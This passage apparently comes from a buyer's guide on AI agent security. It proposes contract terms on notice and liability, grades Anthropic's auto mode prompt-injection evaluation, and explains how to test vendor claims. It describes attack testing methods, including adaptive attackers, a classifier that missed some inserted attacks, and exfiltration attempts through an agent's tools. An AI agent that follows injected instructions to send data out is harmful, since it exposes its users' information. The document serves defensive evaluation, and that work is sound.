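- **Notice of changes:** The vendor warns the buyer before it changes a model, tool, permission or default setting. Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before making auto mode their default, and it lets them fix the default mode or turn auto mode off. Fixing the mode doesn't necessarily keep the model or classifier the same, so the contract should mention those separately.
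- **Notice of attacks:** The vendor tells the buyer within a fixed number of days about any working attack on the product, including one it has decided not to fix.
- **Retesting:** The buyer may repeat its trial after a change, and can delay the change or leave the contract if the results fall below an agreed level.
- **Records:** The vendor keeps the model's inputs and tool calls long enough for an investigator to trace an attack.

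A vendor can't honestly guarantee that no injection will succeed, but it can accept liability for limits it controls. If it promises that the agent can't write to anyone outside the company, it should pay when the agent sends such a message through software the vendor runs. The buyer would remain responsible for permissions it added against the vendor's advice. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, the buyer should compare that cap with the largest loss found in tests where the tester controlled the agent's tools.

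These terms are worth having even where AI laws already apply. Anthropic has a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but describes it as covering systemic risk. A buyer shouldn't assume that such a framework supports a security claim about one office product.

### Grading the auto mode claim

In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that no attack in an independent evaluation had succeeded against its models in auto mode. The table checks that claim against the evidence list.

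| Evidence | What Anthropic published | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Product and settings | Claude Code version 2.1.205 and three named models, but with a browser connection built by the testers | Partial |
| Safeguards on and off | No successes in auto mode, and 0.09% on average with permission checks bypassed | Good |
| Adaptive attackers | Attacks developed against an older model and not revised to beat auto mode | Missing |
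| Held-out attacks | 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen | Good |
| Counts | 0 of 720 attempts per model, and therefore 0 of 72 scenarios | Good |
| Changes in the system | A clear definition of harm, but no explanation of how testers checked for it | Partial |
| Attacks hidden from the user | No figures, though none were needed for auto mode because nothing succeeded | Not needed |
| Tasks and false alarms | Blocked actions at one customer, without a count of mistaken blocks | Missing |
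| An agent that obeys the attacker | Apollo's test of the classifier, which missed 7% of inserted attacks, but no list of what an attacker could then do | Partial |
| Retesting | A second Apollo test after the classifier improved, but no commitment to repeat the tests after later changes | Partial |
| Past reports | None listed | Missing |

This is more evidence than most vendors provide. It supports the sentence Anthropic published but not Cat Wu's much broader remark about "every attack", because the attackers didn't adapt to auto mode, whereas Johann Rehberger later did.

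The claim also applies to fewer products than customers might think. When Anthropic announced the change for other Claude apps in October, it said the August data was specific to Claude Code. Claude Cowork users can look at the July browser test, but buyers of other apps should ask for results from those apps.

### Grading four common claims

No test can support a vendor's claim that prompt injection is "not an issue." The vendor may mean that attacks rarely succeed, that the customer is responsible for them, or that nobody has reported one. A buyer should ask which the vendor means, because each claim needs different evidence.

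A buyer can accept the statement "There were no successes in this test" if the vendor also describes the product, the attackers and the number of attempts. The statement doesn't cover other attacks. Without those details, the buyer can't tell a thorough test from a trivial one.

The claim "it reduces the risk" is acceptable if the vendor says by how much and compared with what. Anthropic can make this claim about auto mode because its browser test compared the same models with and without it. Without a comparison, the claim means little, because even a filter that stops one attack in a thousand reduces the risk.

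The claim that an agent "cannot send data outside" is the strongest and the easiest to disprove. It is true only if software outside the model blocks every route out under the stated settings. The buyer can test this by having a tester control the agent's tools and try to send a marked document out through each route. If the document gets out by any route, the claim is false, even if the model resisted every attack in the vendor's own tests.
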